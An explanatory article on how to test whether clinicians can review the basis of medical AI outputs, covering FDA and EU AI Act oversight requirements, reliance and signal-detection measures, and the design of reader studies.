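# How to test whether clinicians can understand the basis of an AI output

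## What it means to review the basis of an AI output

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate risks, mark suspicious findings on scans and suggest treatments. A clinician usually still makes the decision, and regulators and hospitals count on the clinician to notice when the software is wrong. Whether the clinician can do so depends partly on the software. *Reviewability* is how far a clinician can tell, from what the system shows, whether an output is well founded in the case at hand. The clinician reviews the output's *basis*, which is the patient data the system used, the reasoning or model behaviour that led from those data to the output, and the evidence behind both.

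*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist using an AI system that has flagged a nodule on a patient's lung scan and given it an 87% probability of being malignant. The radiologist sees that number and a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that weighed most in the result. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist cannot say, because she knows which region mattered but not what about it led to the 87% figure.

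A clinician given an AI's score for a nodule can read the scan herself, compare it with an older one or order a biopsy. These steps check the nodule itself, and she could take them without any AI. Reviewing the basis of the score would mean finding out, for instance, whether it rests on a sound reason for suspicion, such as the nodule's ragged edge, or an unsound one, such as a surgical clip next to it.

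### Four things an evaluation might show

Suppose the hospital runs a reader study in which radiologists judge a set of scans with and without the software, and the evaluators score their judgments against biopsy results.

The radiologists' diagnoses may become more accurate, but this is a result of the radiologists and the software together. Accuracy can improve without any review if the software is good and the radiologists defer to it.

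The study may also show how often the radiologists follow the software. Researchers use the term *reliance* for whether clinicians follow or override an output. Following it often is desirable only if the software is nearly always right. Otherwise it may indicate *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion too readily, including when it is wrong. Experience does not seem to protect against this bias. Ankolekar cites a prospective study of mammogram reading in which incorrect AI suggestions led radiologists towards the wrong diagnosis, whatever their experience.

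A single override rate does not show how well radiologists catch errors. If they override 40 of 100 wrong outputs and 10 of 100 right ones, their *discrimination* is the difference, 30 percentage points. A radiologist who overrides a quarter of the wrong outputs and a quarter of the right ones has the same overall override rate but a discrimination of zero.

Radiologists can discriminate well between right and wrong scores without understanding the basis for them. A skilled radiologist will disagree with a wrong score because she has seen the nodule herself, and she may have learned nothing from the heatmap. To show understanding, she would have to identify what in the scan produced the score and judge whether it is a good reason for this patient. Records of her decisions do not show this, so the evaluator has to ask her.

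### Outputs and explanations

An AI output may be a risk score, a mark on an image, a ranked list of diagnoses or treatments, a single recommendation, or a paragraph of text from a language model. An *explanation* is anything shown with the output to convey its basis. Four kinds of explanation are common, and each is incomplete.

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) discusses what critics call the interpretability gap, in which a heatmap marks an area as important without showing which property of the area counted. The clinician has to infer the property, and since people tend to confirm their own perceptions, she will probably assume that the model responded to whatever she finds important there.

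Software that works from patient records often ranks the inputs, such as age, kidney function and earlier admissions, by their weight in the result. As Ankolekar points out, this ranking does not show how the inputs interacted or why a particular threshold mattered. A creatinine value near the top of the list might have raised the predicted risk by itself, or only in combination with a drug further down.

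Written rationales can name the property that a heatmap doesn't identify. They read like a colleague's reasoning, which makes them appealing but can also mislead, because a rationale can be medically plausible and still have little to do with how the model reached its output. The same concern applies to heatmaps and input rankings when a separate method reconstructs them after the fact. Researchers call such explanations *post hoc*.

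Citations identify the guideline or trial behind a recommendation, and a clinician can check them outside the system if she has time. But even a genuine and relevant trial may have enrolled patients very different from her own, and she cannot learn this from the citation alone.

All four belong to a single output. Developers also publish general information about a model, such as what data they trained it on, which patients they tested it on, and how often it was right. This information is the same for every patient. It helps a hospital decide whether a tool suits its population, and a clinician may learn from it that nobody has tested the model on patients like hers. But to find out that today's score rests on a laboratory value someone typed in wrongly, she needs the basis of that particular output. Much of what vendors offer as transparency is general information.

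### The fourth criterion in US law

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on reviewability. Federal law exempts decision support software from device regulation if it meets four criteria. It must not process medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as records and guidelines, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Fourth, the developer must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them to diagnose or treat an individual patient.

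The lung nodule software would fail the first criterion because it analyses an image, so it would remain a device however good its explanations were. The fourth criterion therefore affects device status only for software that works from records, test results and published evidence. That criterion is still the most explicit official account of what review requires.

The current reading of it is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in another way. The agency recommends that they provide:

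- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the intended patients;
- the input data it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality they must have;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the study results, so that clinicians can judge whether these fit their own patients;
- with the output, relevant information about the individual patient and about what is known and unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

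Only the last item concerns the individual output. FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the logic applied to their patient, for example which criteria in a practice guideline the patient's data matched. It also warns against information overload and asks developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first.

Two of the agency's worked examples are tools that rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies for the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The tool for cancer drugs meets the criterion because it gives the clinician the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The tool for depression fails because it does not provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies. A third tool, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram, had a training set of 100,000 cases from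 10 clinical sites and comes with a summary of its performance. It still fails because it does not adequately disclose its inputs, the make-up of its datasets or the key variables that influenced the recommendation.

FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. An alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore remains a device. So does a tool that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours, although the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against a similar tool that predicts future events without that urgency. One reason is that urgency increases automation bias, which the agency divides into errors of commission (following incorrect advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because no prompt came). The law firm Covington (2026), commenting on the 6 January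 version that this one replaced, noted that the agency had moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth but had still not made clear when a decision is "time critical". An evaluator will have to decide this for the tool being tested by finding out how much time its users actually have.

The guidance has one sentence on testing: in some cases, developers may need usability testing to evaluate whether their implementation meets the criterion. FDA does not specify a method, a number of participants or a pass mark. In its worked examples, it reasons from what the software discloses and expects the clinician to have enough time and training to use that information. A developer could follow every recommendation without watching a clinician try to review an output. Covington also notes that the agency does not directly address how AI-enabled products could meet the criteria. This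 is a serious gap because it is far easier to explain how a patient was matched to a guideline than how a neural network works.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union starts from the person who does the overseeing. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, which incorporates this year's amendments, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Many clinical AI systems fall into the high-risk category, particularly those that EU law regulates as medical devices. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversight can, as appropriate and proportionate:

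- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- correctly interpret its output;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

A hospital policy can give staff the power to override or stop an AI system, and an inspector can confirm that they have it, but no policy can give them the abilities of understanding, awareness and correct interpretation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reads the article as requiring that oversight staff be able to understand the system and interpret its outputs correctly. The article specifies no test or threshold for this.

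The part that depends on ability can be called *cognitive oversight*, which here means understanding and judging an AI output, as opposed to merely having the authority to approve or refuse it. The term has no settled definition and does not appear in the US guidance or Article 14. For example, a doctor who must sign off every recommendation but has no way to tell a good one from a bad one has authority without cognitive oversight.

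Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk because it is, or is part of, a regulated product such as a medical device. Most clinical tools will come under the later date. A system already on the market by then will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

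The requirement may also be narrowed before it applies. The same regulation allows the Commission to limit particular requirements, including those of Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the Commission's proposed reform of medical device law would make the device rules the primary framework for such products. On 25 November, the Spanish outlet Redacción Médica reported that the European Parliament would vote on the reform in December (*La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

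### Whether clinicians need the basis at all

Both bodies of law rest on the assumption that a clinician should be able to examine the basis of an output. Not everyone agrees, and Holm names the two sides. According to the *Explanation View*, a clinician is justified in using the output of a black-box system, one too complex for people to follow, only if she has an explanation that lets her understand why the system produced it. According to the *Validation View*, it is enough that the system has met the safety and reliability standards that medicine applies to drugs and devices.

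The best argument for the Validation View is a comparison with drugs. Doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism is still unknown after decades of research, and they are right to, because randomised trials have shown that the medicines work. Requiring clinicians to understand the mechanism of an equally well-tested AI system would hold it to a standard that medicine does not apply elsewhere. Supporters add that today's explanations can do harm, since a rationale that does not reflect how the model produced its output gives the clinician a false impression of understanding. They would put the effort into validating systems in many populations and checking that marginalised groups do not get worse results.

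Holm defends the Explanation View with a case from Bjerring and Busch. An opaque system ranks the treatment options for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why this operation should turn out better than the alternatives. That is a large gap if doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. Holm accepts that validation alone may justify deferring to a system in some decisions, but he asks for more where shared decision-making applies.

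The case is persuasive, but it does not show that the doctor needs an account of the model's inner workings. A trial comparing the two operations in similar patients might help her more, and it is also part of the basis. Holm's reply to the charge that post hoc explanations are false is less convincing. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which explains how gases behave even though it simplifies. But the gas law is accepted as an explanation because it has been tested, and Holm grants that explanation methods have not yet met the same standard.

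The two views lead to different studies. An evaluator who holds the Validation View would compare patients' outcomes with and without the system, broken down by subgroup, and would value explanations only to the extent that they improved outcomes. An evaluator who holds the Explanation View has to ask clinicians why the system gave a particular patient 87%, what would have lowered the figure, whether the system's reason is a good one in her case, and whether they could explain it to her. The evaluator must also check the answers against what the model actually did, because otherwise a clinician could pass by fluently explaining the wrong reason.

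Lawmakers expect clinicians to notice which individual AI outputs are unsound, whereas nobody expects a doctor to notice which individual tablets will fail. The US exemption depends on clinicians being able to review the basis of an output, and Article 14 relies on human oversight to address risks that persist after the other safeguards. Someone who holds the Validation View consistently can give up that expectation and look for protection elsewhere. A developer or hospital that lists clinician review among its safeguards cannot, because it is claiming that clinicians can recognize unsound outputs, and a trial of patient outcomes does not test that claim.

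## Why higher accuracy does not show that clinicians can review the output

Most studies of diagnostic AI measure accuracy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, and accuracy was the main measure in 39 of the 73 diagnostic studies with a quantifiable outcome. Relatively few of the 140 looked at patient outcomes or at whether clinicians' trust matched the AI's reliability. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) examined 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Accuracy was the most common measure in these experiments too, used in 16 of them.

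But accuracy can rise simply because clinicians defer to a good AI.

### Two ways to score 85

Suppose radiologists read 100 scans, each showing one lung nodule, and call each nodule malignant or benign. They answer on their own, then again after seeing the AI's answer with a heatmap. Biopsies supply the correct answers. The table gives fictitious results for two groups of radiologists. One group switches to the AI's answer whenever it differs from their own, and the other is selective about when to switch.

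| First answers | Scans | Right in the end: copying group | Right in the end: selective group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist and AI both right | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Only the radiologist right | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Only the AI right | 23 | 23 | 17 |
| Both wrong | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 85 |

The radiologists alone score 70 and the AI alone scores 85. With the AI, both groups score 85, a gain of 15 points, so a study that reported only accuracy would show the same result for both. But the group that copied the AI could have given its second answers without looking at the scans.

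Even the selective group's gain comes mostly from following the AI, rather than from choosing when to follow it. The AI is right in 23 of the 31 disagreements, so anyone who moves towards it will gain on average. The selective group follows it in 19 of them, 17 times when it is right and twice when it is wrong. If the group had picked those 19 cases at random, it would on average have adopted 23 × 19/31 = 14.1 of the AI's correct answers and kept 8 × 12/31 = 3.1 of its own correct answers. Adding the 62 cases where both were right gives a score of about 79.2.

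Of the 15-point gain, 9.2 points come from following the AI at that rate and 5.8 come from choosing when to follow it. The 5.8 points are unlikely to be luck, since someone who followed the AI at random would do this well only about once in 45 attempts. In the copying group, all 15 points come from following the AI.

Many studies show clinicians the AI's output from the start and never record a first answer, which makes it even harder to tell what their accuracy results show about review. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for which patterns of reliance are compatible with a given accuracy. If an AI is right in 85 of 100 cases, a clinician can also be right in 85 after overriding anywhere from none to 30 of its outputs, provided that half of the overrides are right. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an explanation can raise accuracy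 solely by making people follow the AI more often. If accuracy rises after a developer adds heatmaps, the heatmaps may have made clinicians more willing to follow the AI without making its output any easier to review.

### Adoption, retention and discrimination

The two groups differ only in the 31 disagreements, so that is where an evaluator should look. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that are now in wide use:

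- *Adoption of right advice*: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer. Schemmer and colleagues call this relative AI reliance.
- *Retention of right answers*: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer. They call this relative self-reliance.

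The copying group has an adoption rate of 100% and a retention rate of 0%. The selective group adopts 17 of 23 corrections (74%) and retains 6 of 8 right answers (75%).

Neither rate means much alone, because a group that ignored the AI would retain 100% of its own right answers. Discrimination combines the two rates. The selective group overrides 75% of the wrong outputs and 26% of the right ones, so its discrimination is the difference, 49 percentage points. The copying group overrides nothing, so its discrimination is zero.

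These figures cover only disagreements. The AI is wrong on 15 of all 100 scans. The selective group overrides 6 of those 15 outputs and 6 of the 85 correct ones, which lowers its discrimination to 33 points. Both figures are legitimate, but researchers have to specify which one they are reporting.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows why the rates need to be read together. They asked 200 lay people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice. Half of the participants also saw highlighted words that had influenced the AI. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Without highlighting, participants kept 71.9% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same participants switched to the AI's answer only 29.6%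 of the time when it was right, compared with about 28% when it was wrong. They barely distinguished right advice from wrong and were mostly just reluctant to change their minds.

With highlighting, adoption rose to 38.9% and retention slipped to 69.5%, so discrimination rose from about 1.5 points to 8. This is more encouraging for explanations, although the rise in adoption was only borderline significant. The results in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) are less encouraging. Explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and there was no sign that they had become better at telling right advice from wrong. So a single score for appropriate reliance can mislead in the same way as accuracy.

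The two measures rest on several assumptions. The evaluator has to record each person's first answer before the AI's output appears, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions don't include this step, and that people may cling to an answer once they have given it. The measures also suit a choice between fixed answers better than a judgement on a scale, although Schemmer and colleagues think they can be extended. At least some of the AI's errors must also follow a pattern that a person could notice, because nobody can learn to spot purely random errors.

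The assumption least suited to a study of review is that cases where the person already agrees with the AI can be left out. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them because such a person shows no observable reliance on the AI. In the example, this removes the seven scans that both the radiologist and the AI got wrong. Suppose that on one of these scans the radiologist notices that the heatmap sits on a surgical clip and corrects her answer. She has done what regulators hope for, but neither measure counts it. Evaluators should report such cases separately.

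Small samples also make the retention rate imprecise. A radiologist who keeps 6 of 8 right answers has a retention rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 93%. A more accurate AI produces fewer wrong outputs to study, which is one reason evaluators add seeded errors (wrong outputs deliberately placed in the case set).

### Sensitivity and threshold

Clinicians may override few wrong outputs because they cannot recognise them, or because they demand very strong evidence before overriding anything. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) summarises the theory as a model of an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity* (d′) is the distance between the typical level of evidence with a signal and the typical level without one, measured in units of the evidence's spread. The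 *criterion* (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two levels.

Here the signal is a wrong output, and the radiologist reports it by overriding. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that she overrides and F the share of right outputs that she overrides. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

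For the selective group, H is 0.75 and F is 0.26, so d′ is about 1.32 and c is about −0.02. A d′ of zero would mean that the group could not tell right outputs from wrong ones. A c near zero means that the group has little bias towards or against overriding outputs, and a large positive c would mean that it rarely overrides them.

The copying group overrides nothing, so H and F are both zero and the formulas give infinities. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, recommends adding one half to each count and one to each total. The copying group's c is then 1.8, which correctly indicates extreme reluctance to override. But its d′ is 0.44, even though the group did not distinguish wrong outputs from right ones, because the same correction raises H, based on 8 wrong outputs, more than F, based on 23 right ones.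 The selective group's d′ falls to 1.20. With so few cases, evaluators should publish the raw counts alongside any d′.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* calculates the best threshold for overriding an output by multiplying the odds that the output is right by the harm of overriding a right output, then dividing by the harm of accepting a wrong one. In the disagreements, the odds that the output is right are 23 to 8. If both mistakes do equal harm, a radiologist should override only when her evidence is at least 2.9 times as likely to arise with a wrong output as with a right one. If accepting a wrong output does five times as much harm as overriding a right one, the threshold drops to about 0.6, and she should override even on weak evidence.

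If accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one are equally serious, the selective group would do best to override far less often, with its sensitivity unchanged. It would then catch only about 3.5 of the 8 wrong outputs instead of 6, but it would also reject fewer right ones, and its accuracy would rise to about 87%. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would see an improvement, even though the group was accepting more wrong outputs and was no better at recognising them.

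*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used signal detection to interpret 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. Four were medical, two on skin cancer and two on colonoscopy. When people disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer in 80% of cases and switched in 20%. They were therefore about 14 percentage points more likely to adopt the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. Berger and colleagues concluded that people followed the AI too little overall and were also poor at telling when to follow it. Encouraging people to trust the AI more would address only the first problem.

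### A benchmark from decision theory

None of these measures shows how well the clinicians could have done with the information they had. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares a person's decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer. The ideal decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right in such a case and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. The payoff can be plain accuracy, as in the example, or it can weight a missed cancer more heavily than an unnecessary biopsy.

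The comparison uses four scores:

- The *baseline* is the better of two fixed policies, always keeping the first answer or always following the AI. In the example this is 85.
- The *benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score. If the scans contain enough information to settle every disagreement correctly, it is 93, because only the seven cases where both were wrong remain wrong.
- The *constrained benchmark* is what the ideal decision-maker would score if it had to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the group did. For the selective group's 19 of 31, it is 62 + 19 + 8 = 89.
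- The last score is the group's own, 85.

The selective group falls 8 points short of the benchmark. Guo and colleagues call the 4 points between 93 and 89 *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too much or too little. Here the group follows it too little, since the ideal decision-maker would follow it in 23 disagreements. The 4 points between 89 and 85 are *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. They then divide each loss by the distance between baseline and benchmark, also 8 points here, which gives 0.5 for each.

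An ideal decision-maker forced to follow the AI every time would also score 85, so the copying group's whole shortfall is reliance loss and its discrimination loss is zero. That does not mean the group can tell when to follow the AI, because it followed the AI every time.

The result also depends on how much the ideal decision-maker can know. Suppose the scans only allow it to sort the disagreements into 19 where the AI is right 18 times and 12 where the AI is right 5 times. It would follow the AI in the 19 and reject it in the 12, for a score of 87. The selective group would now be following the AI as often as it should, and its entire shortfall would be discrimination loss, even though its behaviour has not changed. Because of this uncertainty, Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower estimate of the benchmark.

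Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. Explanations had not measurably improved performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that over-reliance reduced performance very little and that most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. They also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' answers. Such a study can hardly show whether people can correct an AI, so it is worth estimating this potential gain from pilot data before recruiting busy clinicians.

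The framework assumes that a person has their own view of each case, consults the AI, and then chooses between the two answers, so it does not fit a clinician who settles on a third diagnosis or a dose between the two suggestions. It also gives explanations no role in the ideal decision, because Guo and colleagues reason that an explanation contains nothing beyond the case and the AI's answer. This is reasonable for someone who already knows how reliable the AI is in every kind of case, but a real clinician does not, and the explanation may be her only clue that something has gone wrong. Researchers can use the framework to measure whether she chose well, but not to determine whether her choice came from reviewing the basis of the AI's answer.

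### Physicians and cited evidence

Most of the evidence on reliance comes from lay people, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology. The AI system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, gives the most relevant passages to a language model, and shows the model's answer with the passages it cites.

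Each physician answered 16 written multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For every question, the physician:

1. chose an answer alone;
2. saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, with relevant sentences highlighted, and rated each passage on whether it contained enough information to support that answer;
3. kept or changed the original answer.

The researchers told physicians to rate the passages regardless of whether they thought CORA was right. They hid the names of the guidelines and textbook so that prestige would not influence the ratings. They did not tell participants that some of CORA's answers were wrong, and they gave no feedback.

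Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The physicians adopted CORA's right answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong (64.3%). When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%) and gave it up in the other 17 (35.4%). By the measures above, their discrimination was about 29 points and their d′ about 0.74. This is clearly better discrimination than copying would show, but physicians who had copied every answer would have scored higher on accuracy, because CORA's own accuracy, which follows from the same counts, was 87.5%.

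The calculation from the 100 scans also applies here. The physicians changed their answer in 127 of these 219 disagreements. If they had changed answers at random at the same rate, they would have gained about 9.7 points. Choosing which answers to change added about 2.9 points, and they lost 0.8 points by changing six right answers that CORA had agreed with. Most of the overall gain therefore required no ability to tell CORA's right answers from its wrong ones.

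The physicians' changes of mind varied greatly with their view of the citations:

| Physician's view of the cited passages | Adopted CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians thought a passage supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues call this *grounding miscalibration*, where an answer looks well supported but is not. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without establishing the claim that cites it. They warn that such a citation may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look as if it has been checked.

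In signal detection terms, perceived support mainly shifted physicians' threshold for changing their answer. They changed it in 75% of disagreements when they saw support and in 25% when they did not, with a shift for right and wrong answers alike. The 92% retention rate is therefore less impressive than it looks, because physicians who saw no support were wary of CORA in general and also rejected 33 of its 50 right answers.

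Answers that seemed well supported were still more likely to be right. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when the majority found a supporting citation and 65.8% when they did not. Physicians had good reason to follow seemingly well-supported answers more readily, but doing so gave them no protection when the support was only apparent.

The study does not establish that the citations caused the changes of mind, because the researchers did not vary the citations or show any group the answers without them. Physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have been more willing to call a passage supportive. No group reconsidered the questions without CORA's answers, so part of the 11.8 points may come from having a second chance to think. The most worrying figure rests on 23 decisions, and its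 confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%.

### Good discrimination without the basis

Suppose the selective radiologists never look at the heatmap. They keep their own answer when they are confident and take the AI's when they are unsure. If they are confident in 12 of the 31 disagreements and right in 6 of those, and the AI is right in 17 of the other 19, they will produce all of the selective group's results, including the discrimination of 49 points and the d′ of 1.32. They would get these results by knowing something about their own reading of the scan, without knowing anything about the AI's.

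Berger and colleagues' data suggest that people can distinguish right AI answers from wrong ones using only their knowledge of the case. The study compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge a case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer or its basis. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right and 53% where it was wrong, a difference of 18 points. Among people who saw the AI's advice, the difference was 14 points. The comparison is rough, since the second person has no earlier answer to defend. People who were more accurate without AI were also more accurate with it.

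Chanda and colleagues came closer to testing whether clinicians can review the output, because they asked physicians directly whether the evidence supported the answer. In the disagreements, physicians found no supporting passage for 25 of 48 wrong answers (52%) and 50 of 171 right ones (29%). They may have noticed real weaknesses in the evidence, but a physician who already knows the right answer is also likely to be unconvinced by a passage cited for a different answer, regardless of the instructions.

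A clinician can also score worse on these measures after reviewing an output properly. If a well-calibrated tool gives each nodule in a group an 87% probability of malignancy, about 13% of them will be benign. A radiologist may examine the basis for the score of one of these benign nodules, correctly judge it to be sound, and diagnose the nodule as malignant, which lowers her retention rate. To find out whether clinicians understood the basis of an output, an evaluator has to vary the explanation while keeping the output the same, and ask the clinicians what the output rests on.

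## Choosing the comparison groups in a reader study

An evaluator has to choose comparison groups in which the explanation varies but the AI output stays the same. In a reader study, clinicians, known as *readers*, judge the same set of cases under two or more conditions, and the evaluator compares the average scores. If there is no biopsy result to score against, the reference answer may be one agreed on by an expert panel.

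The reference answer should be independent of the AI. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) had eight sleep professionals mark arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) in overnight recordings. The researchers scored the marks against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI. By that standard, both the AI and the professionals who used it did significantly better than professionals working alone. Some of this lead may reflect the AI having learned that standard's conventions, which is a good reason to score against a second reference as well, as Kraft and colleagues did with a consensus of several annotators.

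### Readers and cases are both samples

If 100 radiologists each read 20 scans, the study has 2,000 answers but far fewer than 2,000 independent observations, because answers from the same radiologist resemble each other, and so do answers about the same scan. The evaluator wants a result that holds for other radiologists and other patients, so the analysis has to treat both the readers and the cases as samples. Statisticians call this *multi-reader multi-case analysis*.

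Suppose every reader judges every case under both conditions, and D is the average difference in accuracy. The uncertainty in D has three parts:

Var(D) = V_readers / R + V_cases / C + V_rest / (R × C)

R is the number of readers and C is the number of cases. V_readers is how much the benefit varies from reader to reader, V_cases is how much it varies from case to case, and V_rest is the remaining noise in individual answers.

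Suppose the benefit has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across readers and 20 across cases, and the remaining noise is 60 points per answer. With 100 readers and 20 cases, the standard error of D is 4.8 points. Doubling the readers lowers it only to 4.6, while doubling the cases lowers it to 3.4. An analysis that averages each reader's answers and then compares the readers leaves out the variation across cases and gives a standard error of 1.7. That figure is correct for generalizing to new readers who judge the same 20 cases, but much too small for generalizing to new patients.

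The middle term is likely to be large in a study of explanations, because a heatmap that helps on one scan can be useless or misleading on the next.

### What each comparison measures

Many evaluations of explanations have no comparison group. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. They sorted the studies into four types of design, none of which is a randomised trial. In one type, clinicians rate an explanation without comparing it with anything. Their ratings show what they think of the explanation, but not whether they judge cases better with it.

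A study with several groups can separate the benefit of the AI from that of the explanation. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues gave 69 physicians 12 chest X-rays each. Every physician saw three without AI, three with the AI's diagnosis, three with the diagnosis and an optional heatmap, and three with the diagnosis and four confirmed examples of the same condition. The AI was right on two-thirds of the images. The table shows how often the physicians were right.

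| What the physician saw | Images the AI got right | Images the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and similar images | 69% | 27% |

Comparing the AI diagnosis alone with no AI measures the benefit of the diagnosis, which was 19 points on the images the AI got right. Comparing the heatmap with the diagnosis alone measures the benefit of the heatmap, which was 1 point on the same images. A study that compared only the heatmap with no AI would have found a gain of 20 points for "explainable AI", nearly all of it due to the diagnosis. The similar images added 5 points, but this could easily be chance, because the 95% confidence interval around each of these figures extends about 12 points either way.

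The group without AI also shows how hard the cases are. Physicians who had the AI's diagnosis were right on 64% of the images the AI got right and 27% of those it got wrong. Over-reliance explains at most part of that gap, because the images the AI got wrong were harder, and physicians without AI also did much worse on them.

An explanation can have a real but small benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with AI alone and 82.7% with AI and an explanation. Thirty-four of them did better with the explanation and 20 did worse.

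### Parallel groups and crossover

In a study with *parallel groups*, each reader works under one condition only, so nothing readers learn in one condition can affect another, but the groups may differ by chance. In the medical experiment of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), the 61 radiologists who saw only the AI's output averaged 11.9 years of experience, and the 52 who also saw an explanation averaged 15.4. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.08), but it could still account for part of any advantage in the explanation group, so evaluators should adjust for experience. They should also report how many readers dropped out of each group, since uneven dropout can make the groups differ systematically despite randomisation.

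In a *crossover* study, each reader works under both conditions. Differences in skill between readers then cancel out, so the study needs fewer readers. The main risk is that readers remember the cases or improve with practice. To limit these effects, evaluators usually leave several weeks between the two sessions and have half the readers start with each condition.

Results are hard to interpret if every reader completes the conditions in the same order. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 images first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. Seeing the same images a second time could have produced both changes. Readers sometimes notice the effect of practice themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Significantly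 Improves Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies by Pathologists* (2020), 14 pathologists graded biopsies alone and later with AI. Five thought they had improved, and three of them attributed this to being more used to the online viewer.

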